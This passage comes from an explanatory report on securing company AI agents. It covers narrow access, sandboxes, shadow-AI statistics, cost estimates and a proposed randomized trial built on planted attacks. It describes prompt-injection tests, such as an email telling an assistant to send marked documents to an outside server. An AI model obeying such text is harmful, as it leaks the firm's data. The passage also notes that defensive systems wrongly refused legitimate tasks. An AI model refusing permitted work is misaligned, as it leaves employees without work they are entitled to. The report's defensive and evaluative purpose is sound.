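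Detection can bias the results in either direction. A firm with good logs finds incidents that a careless firm misses, which makes good security look worse than it is. But a firm that investigates an incident may discover that its AI had too much access, and would then tell an interviewer about both. A firm whose AI had the same excessive access but no incident might believe its access was fine. This difference can make limiting access look more effective than it is.

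### Objections and replies

Many firms have not finished applying zero trust to people, so critics can reasonably doubt that these firms will manage it for agents. Only 35% of firms in the 2023 claims study managed administrator rights on employees' computers. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed 26% of the most critical software flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. In an identity-security survey by the training organisation SANS (2026), 92% of organisations did not change the credentials of software accounts every 90 days.

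However, a firm can restrict one agent without rebuilding its whole network. It can give a new invoice agent a narrow account, a sandbox and a short list of permitted network destinations from the first day, when nobody yet depends on wider access. This argument is weaker for an assistant that searches company documents, because the assistant inherits any problems in employees' existing permissions.

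Another objection is that controls slow people down and drive them to unapproved tools. Such tools are common. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that 67% of users reach AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts, and reports that they submitted source code more often than any other type of data. Saviynt found that 75% of organisations had discovered unsanctioned AI tools. However, one popular figure overstates unapproved use. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that unapproved use tripled to 45% of employees, but the company's full report counts all regular use, "authorized or not".

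None of these figures shows that strict controls cause unapproved use. Between IBM's 2025 and 2026 studies, the share of organisations with strict approval processes for AI fell from 45% to 38%, while the share with incidents involving unapproved AI rose from 20% to 43%. These changes hint that strict approval reduces unapproved use, but the evidence is weak because the two studies used different organisations. The objection is more convincing against controls that constantly interrupt employees, and a firm can favour controls that employees seldom notice, such as sandboxes.

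Critics can also object that the published frameworks cite little evidence about outcomes. The NSA's example of a contained intruder, for instance, includes no measurements. Defenders can answer that some benefits follow from the design and need no trial to establish them. An attacker who misleads an AI assistant cannot use it to steal documents that the assistant cannot open.

That answer applies to only one assistant and one route. Evidence from real firms is needed to show whether the attacker will find another route, whether administrators will keep the permissions narrow for years, and whether the firm will avoid enough loss to justify the expense.

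### Money, delay and lost work

Technical checks cause very little delay. Arceo and Narsing's permission check and Jing's approval gate each added only milliseconds. Lost work is a bigger drawback. Jing's full system refused some legitimate tasks, and some of the designs that protect agents from hostile text lost far more work in benchmark tests.

Whether these measures are financially worthwhile depends almost entirely on which evidence a firm believes. If the example firm has a 5% chance each year of an AI-related breach costing $4.99 million, the average IBM reports, its expected loss is about $250,000 a year. The first round of its permissions clean-up costs $180,000 (3,000 hours at $60 an hour).

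| Assumption about the clean-up | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| It reduces incidents as much as Teleport's ratio implies (78%) | $194,000 |
| It reduces the cost of a breach as much as IBM's figure for access management implies (4.5%) | $11,000 |

The clean-up would pay for itself within a year on the first assumption and in 16 years on the second, even without any further reviews. To use either figure, the firm would have to treat a correlation as an effect. The chance of a breach is also a guess, and doubling it would double both savings. A firm with especially sensitive documents might reasonably pay for the clean-up anyway, since one very large breach could cost far more than the average.

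### A study that could settle the matter

An experiment could separate the effect of the controls from the effects of heavier use, better detection and general competence. An experiment that counted real breaches would be hard to run because they are rare. If 4% of firms had a breach each year and the controls halved that, a trial would need about 1,140 firms with the controls and 1,140 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Planted attacks avoid this problem because the organisers choose how many to carry out.

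Suppose a large company has 12 business units that use similar agents. It draws lots to decide when each unit receives a package of controls, which might consist of narrower data access, task-based credentials, a sandbox with egress control and a rehearsed shutdown. Units keep their existing protection while they wait.

| Units | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
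| A, B, C | Existing | New | New | New | New |
| D, E, F | Existing | Existing | New | New | New |
| G, H, I | Existing | Existing | Existing | New | New |
| J, K, L | Existing | Existing | Existing | Existing | New |

Each unit faces ten planted attacks in each two-month period, for a total of 600, half of them on units with the new controls. One attack might be an email instructing an assistant to send marked test documents to a server that the company secretly owns. Others could use a copied token, a hostile connector or, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, a prompt that an employee pastes in.

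Drawing lots for the order in which units adopt the controls stops the most competent units from going first. The staggered start lets evaluators compare units that have the controls with units that don't yet have them during the same two months, which separates the effect of the controls from changes in the models. If a provider releases a more robust model in month 5, attacks will fail more often in every unit, and a simple before-and-after comparison would make the controls look more effective than they are.

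The organisers should agree on the measures before they start:

- **Data reached:** how many marked documents the agent opened without needing them, and how many arrived at the test server.
- **Time to contain:** the time from the first hostile tool call to the last successful use of any credential involved. If nobody stops an attack, the organisers record it as uncontained and keep it in the results.
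- **Lost work:** legitimate tasks completed, actions wrongly refused and time spent waiting for approval.
- **Unapproved AI use:** the number of employees who contact AI services that the company has not approved.

If the new controls cut the share of attempted thefts that succeed from 30% to 15%, about 120 independent attacks in each group would usually be enough to detect the change. The trial has 300 in each group because attacks on the same unit tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Outside testers should design the attacks, and some of them should know the controls so that they can adapt. The security team should not know which alerts are tests.

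The trial would test all the controls together, so it could not show which had the most effect. Results from one company might also not apply to another, and the trial would include only attacks that the testers thought of. Several companies could run the same trial and pool their results.

Insurers are in the best position to find out whether fewer successful test attacks mean smaller losses. Marsh McLennan already collects security questionnaires and claims data. It could add questions about what each firm's AI agents can access and how heavily the firm uses them, then follow the same firms for several years. Analysts could then compare the number and size of claims among firms that use AI to a similar extent.
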